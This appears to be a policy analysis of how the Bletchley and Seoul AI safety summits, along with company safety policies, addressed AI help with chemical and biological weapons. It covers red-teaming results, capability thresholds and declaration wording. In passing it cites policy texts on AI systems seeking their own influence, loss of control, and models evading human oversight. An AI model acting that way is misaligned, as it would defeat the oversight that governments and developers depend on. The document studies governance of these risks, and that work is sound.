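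Governments hold classified knowledge about past weapons programmes and present plots, which companies cannot get by hiring experts. This advantage is smaller for the more common question of whether a chatbot helps a beginner through ordinary laboratory work, which a company or university can test without classified information. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Mian told the MPs that there were "clear limitations" to how much the government could publish about its most sensitive tests, so outsiders would have to take some of the results on trust. The argument is about who should look for the danger and does not show how large the danger is.

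Clifford was much more cautious on this point than he had been in June. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from current models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether a model could help to plan a biological attack from end to end. The urgency came from the models he expected next, and he called the moment "the calm before the storm". GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024. More investment generally made models more capable, but even their developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do in a particular field.

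The other reason was diplomatic. Sunak invited China despite objections from within his own party, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that China belonged to none of the groups, such as the G7 and the OECD, in which richer countries already discussed AI. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview after the summit, Clifford recalled meeting little resistance when negotiating in Beijing. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI had a list of risks very similar to the one familiar in the West, including CBRN.

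Governments can agree more easily on weapons risk than on bias and discrimination. None of them wants terrorists to acquire a pathogen, and a discussion limited to non-state actors doesn't require any of them to give anything up. They disagree, however, about what counts as unfair and whether bias is a safety issue at all. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, suggested that countries will readily call a new technology important, and that the difficulty starts when somebody proposes limits. Clifford thought that was fair. He had always expected the global layer of agreement to be "thin", with closer cooperation among Western states beneath it, and he doubted that China would have signed even that much once it felt less far behind.

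### The dispute over speculative and present harms

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), written for Connected by Data, set out their case. They objected to an agenda of "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers were also helping to shape the rules. They gave examples of people fired by an algorithm, denied fair treatment for a loan because of their postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

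The letter complained about who was included in the discussions and about their subject matter. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had been left out. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group argued that talk of apocalyptic risks distracted from the British state's use of AI, which was already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

The passages that Cantwell-Corn quoted do not mention biological or chemical weapons. The signatories were dismissing human extinction as speculative, and their criticism extended to weapons by association. This is a gap in their case, because someone can doubt that machines will take over and still worry that a terrorist could use AI to help make a weapon. But Sunak had listed both dangers under one "stark warning", so he had little reason to object if critics did not separate them.

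Some researchers objected to the word "frontier". In July Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was responding to the four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum, which counted only models that exceed the best in existence. The British definition also included models that match the best, so his criticism applies less strongly to it. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre raised a stronger objection, that most of the risks attributed to frontier AI apply equally to the task-specific systems already on sale, the kind Sunak had used as examples of AI's benefits. The proposals would identify problems over time but had no mechanism to limit the harm.

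Not all the critics rejected the government's remedy. An academic writing in The Conversation was wary of fears about superintelligent machines but argued that states lacked the sustained investment they needed in testing and verification.

Officials rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was mistaken because models only a year away might be very powerful. He agreed that bias was a safety risk and said the summit had discussed it. In one demonstration, researchers had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. Mian said that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". The government had also held preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy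 and others, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had hosted a meeting with civil society groups.

These replies show that the organisers did not ignore present harms, but they do not refute the complaint about priorities. Clifford also told the MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and the scope document had set out the same focus in September. The critics' letter contained no evidence that this focus took money, staff or ministers' time away from work on bias or surveillance. Officials pointed to work under way elsewhere in government without showing that it was adequate. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed about the word "speculative", since the government's case for urgency rested on models that nobody had yet released.

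### Sunak's later work for AI companies

Sunak left office in July 2024 and has since taken paid work in the industry. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), published that October, cleared him, with conditions, to become a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. A separate letter covered a similar paid post at Microsoft. He told the committee that his work for Anthropic would concern macroeconomic and geopolitical trends, and that he would give his fee to a charity he and his wife had founded.

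The appointments could strengthen the suspicion, already raised in the open letter, that the companies and the government had been too close. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic role. His only recorded meeting with the company was a round table in May 2023 that included its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the committee acknowledged that people could see some of his initiatives as beneficial to such a company. It barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic for two years after he left office, until July 2026, and from ever using privileged information.

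## The safety policies the UK requested from AI companies before Bletchley

Sunak had decided against early regulation, so the government could only ask AI companies what they were doing about the dangers he described. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked several of them in September 2023. On 27 October, the day after Sunak's speech, the government announced their answers and published its own paper to help people understand them.

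Official sources disagree about how many companies took part. The UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's page of links on the summit website, *Policy Updates* (2023), includes a seventh, the American chatbot company Inflection. Nate Soares called Inflection "a late addition" in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite pause on progress towards AI that is smarter than people.) Seven companies therefore published policies, though the early outside reviews cover only six.

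The UK government organised the answers under nine headings. Many leading companies had already made promises to the White House in July on six of them:

- testing models and attacking them to find faults, known as red teaming
- sharing information with governments and users
- security, including protection of a model's weights, the numbers that a company would lose if someone stole the model
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
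- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks

The other three were responsible capability scaling, the prevention and monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data. Google DeepMind said the request covered seven areas, but its answer covers all nine subjects, so the company and the government may have counted differently.

### The government's menu

The companion paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), sets out 42 practices under the nine headings. Officials had collected them from companies, academics and civil society groups. They called the list a "potential menu", said that no company had to adopt any particular combination, and warned that some practices might be technically infeasible.

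Responsible capability scaling was the most ambitious item. It means deciding in advance what to do as models become more capable, while there is still time to think and before a finished product is waiting for release. Officials described a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before it starts development and again before release.
2. It sets thresholds based on outcomes it wants to avoid, and ties them to observations specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has reached one.
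3. It commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, and reassesses the remaining risk once they are in place.
4. It tells the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release.
5. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company pauses training or restricts access.

The second step was the hard one because, as the UK government acknowledged, evaluation science was too new to supply tests that would reliably catch every risk. The government suggested that companies also use expert forecasts and unexpected findings. It recommended setting thresholds conservatively, because a model might otherwise become dangerous between tests.

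Officials illustrated a threshold with cyber-attacks and fraud, a surprising choice so soon after Sunak had put weapons first. Fraud may be an easier example because it happens often enough to be counted. But the passage on thresholds gave companies no guidance on where to set a threshold for weapons.

Weapons appear under three other headings. Under model evaluation, the UK government suggested testing whether a model could help users develop, design, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, for instance by troubleshooting their efforts. It wanted independent testers to have enough time, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and access to versions without safeguards. Some tests might need a secure setting and officials with security clearance.

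To prevent misuse, officials proposed filters to block requests for advice on building weapons, and filters on the model's answers. They also proposed that companies check some customers' identities and prepare to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency. They suggested searching training data for material about weapons manufacture, with help from biosecurity experts because other people might not recognise it. They conceded that a model might still work out what its developers had removed.

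Most of the measures against misuse depend on the company running the model on its own computers. The UK government recognised that a company cannot recall an open model, but thought the benefits of open models might sometimes outweigh the risks. It asked companies only to consider the benefits and risks.

### Three answers on weapons

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all mentioned biological risk in their answers, but they had done very different amounts of work on it.

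| Company | Biological or chemical misuse | Testing | What would follow from a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Had tested GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 | Promises "a spectrum of actions", without yet tying one to a result |
| Microsoft | Names biosecurity among dangerous capabilities | Planned outside tests of highly capable models it might train itself | Reviews models jointly with OpenAI above general capability thresholds |
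| Google DeepMind | Names biological and chemical weapons | Was developing biosecurity tests | Was exploring risk categories with recommended safeguards |

OpenAI (2023) reported the results of tests done before GPT-4's release that March. Testers put a set of questions about CBRN weapons both to the model and to ordinary search engines. With GPT-4 they finished their research sooner, in some cases by several hours, and the information was no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough on its own for someone to develop or acquire such weapons. It saw the main danger as GPT-4's ability to find public but obscure information and present it in a form a non-expert could understand.

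This was the comparison with web search that the government's discussion paper had found missing, but it was rough. In its answer to the UK, OpenAI didn't say how many testers or questions there were. It reported how quickly people found information, which doesn't show that they could do more with it. The testers also chose the questions, and a novice might not have known to ask them.

The company also tested whether its image generator, DALL-E 3, could produce useful diagrams or visual instructions. Testers found minimal risk because the model was inaccurate on these subjects and refused some requests, and because anyone following its instructions would still have needed the materials.

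OpenAI did not report what it had done about the weapons findings on GPT-4, though it said that after the cybersecurity tests it had trained the model to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. Its examples of what it filtered out of its training data included hate speech, adult content and spam, but nothing about weapons. It may have taken other steps that it left out of the policy.

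Microsoft was then mainly a distributor of OpenAI's most advanced models, and it asked for the two companies' answers to be read together. Since 2021 the companies had run a joint Deployment Safety Board. Models above agreed capability thresholds triggered a review by the board before release, but Microsoft described the thresholds in general terms and did not connect them to weapons. It planned to have independent experts test any highly capable model it trained itself, including for biosecurity risks. Matthew Gray, who reviewed the policies with Soares for MIRI, wrote that Microsoft never brought up biorisks. He was mistaken, but the reference in the testing plan is easy to miss.

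Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that future systems could plausibly develop biological or chemical weapons, or help people do so. It had tested its released language models for content safety and fairness. Tests for dangerous capabilities, with biosecurity among the priorities, were still in development.

Google DeepMind also makes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Gray noticed that when the company discussed monitoring AlphaFold, it wrote about using the records to count benefits to researchers. He would have preferred to hear whether anyone was checking for users who generated harmful proteins. His example is slightly off, because AlphaFold doesn't design new proteins, but the question is reasonable for tools that do.

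### From a test result to a decision

Google DeepMind's answer shows that a company can take a danger seriously, test for it, and have a fairly elaborate process, yet still not commit to any particular response to the results.

The company was exploring a system that would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, staff would check that the model was not much more capable than predicted. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, and an expert committee could change the category based on new evidence. Safeguards for the higher categories might include strict information security, tracking where the model was in use so that the company could withdraw it, and internal review before anyone extended its abilities.

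The proposal was provisional. Google DeepMind thought existing models were unlikely to need such a system, and it described designing one as an open scientific problem. In the meantime, a council of senior staff used assessments and test results to recommend whether a project should go ahead. A worrying biosecurity result could therefore have stopped a model, but the proposed categories did not yet require that.

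OpenAI was also still writing its policy in October, then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy and later renamed the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the framework's publication to December 2023, about seven weeks after the government announced the companies' answers. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that under the framework, OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once before adding safeguards and once after.

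If testers found that a new model could seriously help someone seeking a biological weapon, and OpenAI scored it "high", the company would add safeguards and score it again. It could release the model if the score fell to "medium". If the score stayed "high", it could continue developing the model but not release it. If a model scored "critical" and no safeguard lowered the score, OpenAI would have to stop developing it. The October document did not include this link between test results and actions.

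OpenAI would still be marking its own homework, to use the government's phrase. It would choose the tests, award the scores and decide how much its safeguards had lowered those scores. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions.

A review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found that Anthropic was the only one of the six companies to have published a scaling policy before Bletchley. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first documents of this kind to September 2023, which makes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the earliest. Soares preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's, mainly because it seemed to take more seriously the prospect of models at ASL-4, one of the higher levels on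 Anthropic's safety scale.

Soares welcomed the idea that companies should write down when they would pause, but complained that even "the very most conscientious labs" gave only vague conditions for doing so. He also thought a company should have to show why it needs to build a more capable model, whereas a scaling policy lets it continue until a test result requires it to stop. This objection depends on his belief that building ever more capable models leads to disaster. Someone worried only about weapons could accept letting companies continue by default, provided the tests were sensitive enough to give a warning in time.

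### The Leverhulme assessment

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored the six companies against all 42 practices in the government's paper. Their group of 15 included specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and security. A policy earned two points for each practice it met, one for each it perhaps met, and none for each it failed to meet, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score. The group converted the totals into percentages and letter grades, with an A starting at 90%.

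| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

Small differences in the table mean very little. One percentage point is less than one of the 84 points, so OpenAI would have tied with Google DeepMind and Microsoft if the reviewers had changed a single "fails" to a "maybe". The gap between those three companies and Meta is too large to be explained by small scoring changes. Meta's low marks came partly from its support for open models, which rules out many of the safeguards on the government's list.

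The scores measure what companies wrote. Amazon lost marks partly because its answer was short. Anthropic said little about its training data because it seems to have thought that the questions about data referred only to what its users typed. The marking was also somewhat unfair, because the companies were answering a request from September, while the reviewers marked them against a paper published on the same day as the answers. Officials had shown the companies that paper in advance, but it isn't clear how long the companies had to respond to it. The reviewers also treated as "best practice" a list that the government had offered as a set of options, in the same week that it said in a press release that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist.

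The total is an even weaker measure of readiness for weapons risk. Every practice counts equally, so research into watermarks counts as much as preparations to pause development. Tests for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons are only one item within a practice worth two points altogether, so a company could ignore them and still get an A.

The reviewers also found that none of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including rapid withdrawal of a model. A company would need to withdraw a model quickly if it discovered after release that the model was giving real help to someone building a weapon.

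MIRI also published two rankings. Soares put Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI, while Gray considered the two about equal, and both put Meta last, as the Leverhulme group did. This agreement is mildly reassuring because Soares and Gray judged the policies' quality, while the Leverhulme group judged whether they matched the government's list. There was no agreement on an absolute standard, and Soares would have given every company an F. Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone, because the companies' prose was hard to tell apart unless somebody wrote something foolish. He recommended looking at what the companies had done.

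### How much the request changed

Most of the work on weapons risks that the companies described had begun before Donelan asked about it. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 at least six months earlier, and Microsoft and OpenAI had set up their joint review process in 2021. Anthropic published its scaling policy in the same month as the request, so it had probably started writing the policy before then.

The White House had also acted before Britain, securing voluntary commitments from the same seven companies on 21 July, as listed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a note by the London law firm Slaughter and May. Microsoft explicitly tied its plan for outside testing, including on biosecurity, to its July commitments. It wrote in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) that the British summit "builds on this work". OpenAI likewise presented its answer as a report on its progress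 since July. It would be hard to find a test for biological or chemical weapons in these three answers that exists because Britain asked for it.

The UK's main contribution was the heading on capability scaling. Of the three subjects it added to the White House's six, only this one requires a company to say what would make it stop scaling. Comparing the companies' answers to the request made it plain that five of the six assessed by the Leverhulme group had no finished policy. OpenAI then published its framework within two months. It was already working on the document by October and might well have finished it without a summit, but the public deadline and a rival's completed policy may have sped it up.

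Donelan also obtained public answers from competing companies, under the same headings and at almost the same time. These were useful even where they changed nothing, and the Leverhulme scores would have been impossible without them. However, her department had no power to check the answers or make companies keep to them. A minister later told the UK Parliament that one of the summit's objectives was to identify appropriate safety measures for individual organisations. By the time of the Bletchley summit, the companies had some tests and several plans for weapons risks, but had stated very few consequences.

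## Bletchley Park, November 2023: what governments signed and what they discussed

The summit opened on 1 November, five days after the government announced the companies' answers. NDTV carried a news agency report that listed terrorists building bioweapons with AI among the topics. On the first day, the attending governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't mention weapons. Biological and chemical weapons appear by name in a separate summary of one discussion, which no government signed.

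### "Cybersecurity and biotechnology"

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. Newspapers wrote that governments had "signed" it, but the UK government describes it more carefully as "agreed by countries attending".

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to its effects on daily life, from housing to justice, and affirms that human rights, fairness, privacy and similar issues need attention. The fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, says that "substantial risks" may arise from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The governments were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also where frontier AI might amplify disinformation. The next sentence warns of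 "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "weapon", "chemical" or "biological". Most readers would take its reference to biotechnology risks to mean biological weapons, the obvious example of deliberate misuse in that field. But the reference also covers laboratory accidents, and chemical weapons fit only as an unnamed example under "such as". The warning of catastrophe refers to the models' "most significant capabilities" in general, so it is not a finding about biology.

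The commitments that follow are equally general. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and set themselves an agenda in two parts:

- to agree on which risks they share and build a scientific understanding of them
- to develop policies in their own countries, which may differ with national circumstances and law, and which include more transparency from companies, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government

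The governments also promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those developers to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse". None of these promises required a government to test whether a model helps someone work with a pathogen.

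An American executive order issued days before the summit was much more specific. CSIS pointed out that it required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower level of computing power than any other kind of model.

### From the British draft to the final text

Britain had circulated a draft on 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by the 25th. Milligan and Deutsch of Bloomberg saw the draft and quoted passages that show some of the later changes.

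| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" arise from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| How control might fail | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
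| Powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted but not in the declaration. The declaration also no longer lists misuse among the most significant risks. However, its word "serious" is no weaker than the earlier "significant", and it kept "catastrophic".

Milligan and Deutsch paraphrased the draft's concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so the exact phrase may have been different. But they did not mention weapons, and journalists who had seen the word "bioweapons" in a diplomatic draft would probably have reported it. The general wording therefore seems to date back at least to mid-October, ten days before Sunak's speech.

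### "Slightly easier"

Delegates spent much of the first day in eight roundtables. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the one on misuse, which covered risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), published the same day, summarises the main points from each roundtable. According to the misuse summary, GPT-4 and equivalent systems "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks". Its examples are cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons.

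The summary's "slightly easier" matches the October discussion paper's "still limited" on the size of the effect. But it says more confidently than officials had a week earlier that there is an effect, and it cites no new evidence. The closest public evidence was OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with search engines. "Slightly easier" fairly describes that result, but the test was about how quickly people found information, while the summary refers to design. The sentence also groups weapons with cyber-attacks, so the claim may rest mostly on evidence about hacking.

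The rest of the misuse summary is more urgent. It predicts that the risks will grow as models become more capable and easier to obtain, and calls for "global and decisive action now". A slight present effect would hardly justify such action, so the argument depends on the forecast, much as Clifford's did when he spoke to MPs a week later.

The summary has a much lower standing than the declaration. The UK government published it "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", after discussing the points with the people who had chaired the tables. It doesn't record who agreed or objected, so it doesn't show that governments at Bletchley agreed that GPT-4 makes weapons easier to design. The sentence on GPT-4 commits nobody, including Canada, whose minister chaired the discussion. It could probably be so specific because a chair can summarise a conversation without getting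 29 participants to accept each word.

Two other roundtables were relevant to misuse. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a session on unpredictable advances. According to its summary, nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Donelan chaired the session on the companies' safety policies. According to that summary, the policies need to improve "in months, not years" and are no substitute for governments that "set standards and regulate". Six days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

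On the second day, ministers discussed the next five years, cooperation and the benefits of AI. Their summaries, in the UK government's second *AI Safety Summit 2023* paper (2023), include a warning about deepfakes and elections but do not mention biological or chemical weapons. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which covers both days, lists misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as three potential sources of harm that participants considered "particularly pressing". Participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

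### The leaders' agreement on testing

Sunak chaired a smaller meeting about testing on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of the outcome, lists leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the EU. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

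These participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The statement mentions national security repeatedly but does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Testing whether a model would help someone with a pathogen would count as national security testing, but so would many other tests.

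Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared standards, and share results with other countries where a model would be used, when it was safe to do so. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the Chair's Summary. But the testing statement doesn't specify how much access testers would get, how long before release they would get it, or what would happen if they found that a model gave real help with a weapon. The UK government's list of possible safety practices, published the week before, had made suggestions on all three points.

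British descriptions of the deal were firmer in documents further removed from the statement itself. On its web page for the statement, the UK government wrote that participants had "agreed to collaborate" on testing, and in the Chair's Summary that they had "agreed to state-led testing" of models before release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) followed the stronger version in its headline but called the agreement non-binding in the article. A UK government press release claimed "a move away from" leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety. That is reasonable as a statement of principle, but the companies still decided what to release.

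Some participants wanted to go further, and the Chair's Summary lists ideas they left for later summits. These included making the voluntary commitments legally binding and having governments test models during training. Another was to treat a model above a certain capability threshold as dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" the model had to pass before release. These gates would have added a consequence, which most of the companies' safety policies lacked.

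Britain launched AISI at the summit. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank explained that the American institute would turn an existing risk framework into practical guidance for regulators, while AISI would concentrate on research and have priority access to powerful computers. He expected AISI's work to be public, though Mian soon warned MPs of limits to that. Frank also counted seven companies that had committed to testing at AISI before release, but the statement names ten.

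### China and the softening question

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him offering to help build a global governance framework and calling for a system to test and assess AI. China then agreed to the declaration but was not among the countries listed in the next day's statement on testing.

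Wu's ministry said he had attended the second day, although Britain did not list him and he did not appear in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that the ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing plan. Dowden had said on the first day that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China. So it is unclear whether China refused the plan or Britain preferred to agree it without China. Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had predicted it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong".

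Britain may have left weapons out of the declaration to get China and other governments to accept it, but this is an inference, and the evidence points both ways. When British officials wrote alone, in their September scope document, they named "biological or cyber-attacks". Two days before the summit, the G7, a much smaller group of democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers that lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Negotiators also removed the word "dangerous" from the declaration, though Milligan and Deutsch's report, published beforehand, cannot show who asked for that.

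However, the general wording on biotechnology seems to have been in Britain's draft already. The testing statement, which China did not join, doesn't name biological or chemical weapons either. China also had no obvious reason to object, since keeping such weapons from terrorists is a shared interest, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) later argued. British officials may have softened the wording in advance because they expected objections, but no government is on record as having asked them to.

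Open models caused clearer disagreement. In Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits. On the same day, the summary of Yi Zeng's roundtable warned that open models might enable misuse. The declaration doesn't mention open release, although a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists has to take a position on it.

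### How observers judged the summit

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the attention. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said the agenda and the American executive order both had "important biosecurity elements", according to NTI's *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards*. But she said this before the summit had produced anything, and added that the work on safeguards would have to follow. Frank, at CSIS, thought China's agreement to the declaration had established a common language for discussing shared interests. That helps with misuse only if governments then use it to discuss something more specific than "biotechnology".

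Drexel doubted that they would. He said American diplomats complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of common concerns, including biological risks. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, when relations between them were poor. The precedent gives some hope that rivals will be willing to cooperate, but the 1968 agreement was a treaty, with far more definite obligations than anything in the declaration.

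The harshest critics objected to the declaration's text. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called it "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", while technology experts quoted in City AM's *AI* called it "doom mongering" and too limited in scope. On weapons, the charge of platitude is easier to support than that of doom mongering, because the declaration never mentions them and so could hardly have exaggerated the danger.

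Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit was a success overall, though he found its agreements "relatively thin on detail". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he listed wider access to bioweapons among the dangers "coming down the track" and considered it manageable. He was worried about hype, writing that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and had paid too little attention to the software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. He was responding to talk of human extinction, but his warning is also a reasonable caution about bioweapons, for which the evidence in 2023 was thin. However, a single successful biological attack could do more damage than years of ordinary cybercrime. Martin also argued that there is "no single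 such thing as AI safety", since each danger needs its own remedy, whereas the declaration covers cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together in one sentence.

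## Seoul, May 2024: governments name chemical and biological weapons

The text that governments agreed at Bletchley mentioned risks in "biotechnology", but weapons appeared only in a summary that nobody signed. On 22 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a text that named chemical and biological weapons. They also planned to work out the point at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

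### Three texts and their signatories

Leaders met online on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day. Organisers used the same invitation list as for Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

| Text | Agreed by | On weapons | On thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Nothing | Nothing |
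| Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration | The same leaders | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Names chemical and biological weapons | Plans to identify them |

The ten countries in the leaders' group were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Britain had listed the same ten, with the EU, in its testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in their declaration, as reproduced by the Australian government. They announced a shared ambition to build an international network for safety research in the annex, which is available separately as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024).

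Seventeen more countries joined the ministers' text, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists China among the governments present. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that China had "engaged" in the discussions on safety but did not explain why China had not signed.

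China had signed a text that mentioned "biotechnology" but did not sign the ministers' statement, which mentioned "weapons". That difference in wording may not be the reason, because the ministers' statement also covered outside evaluation of models and thresholds, and China may have objected to either of those. China had also not signed the Bletchley testing statement, which does not mention weapons.

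### What the sentence on weapons covers

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. The help could consist of "advancing" any of four acts: developing such a weapon, producing it, acquiring it or using it. Help with the means of delivering one counts too. The passage is in the third paragraph on safety in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

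The ministers wrote "could" and "potential", so they were not claiming that any existing model had this ability. The chair's summary at Bletchley had included the stronger remark that GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier". They also wanted to judge capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Under that approach, a model that can give dangerous help may still be acceptable to release if its safeguards work.

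"Non-state actors" means terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The term leaves out government weapons programmes, as did the UK's scope document for Bletchley. This omission matters a lot for biological design tools, which mainly help experts, including those in state laboratories. It was probably also necessary for agreement, since governments would have been more likely to accuse one another over a text about state programmes.

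The four acts cover most of the steps from an idea to an attack. The sentence covers help with acquiring materials alone, and the word "advancing" means that the help need not lead to a finished weapon. The ministers left out stockpiling and transfer, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans, but a language model would be less useful for those.

The ministers named only chemical and biological weapons, leaving out cyber-attacks and the nuclear and radiological weapons that the G7's code of conduct had included the previous autumn. The need for fissile material is a fair reason to leave out nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for radiological weapons, which the UK's own Annex B had mentioned. But chemical and biological weapons were one of two examples the ministers gave, along with a model that evades human oversight, so the omissions do not show that they thought the other dangers were minor.

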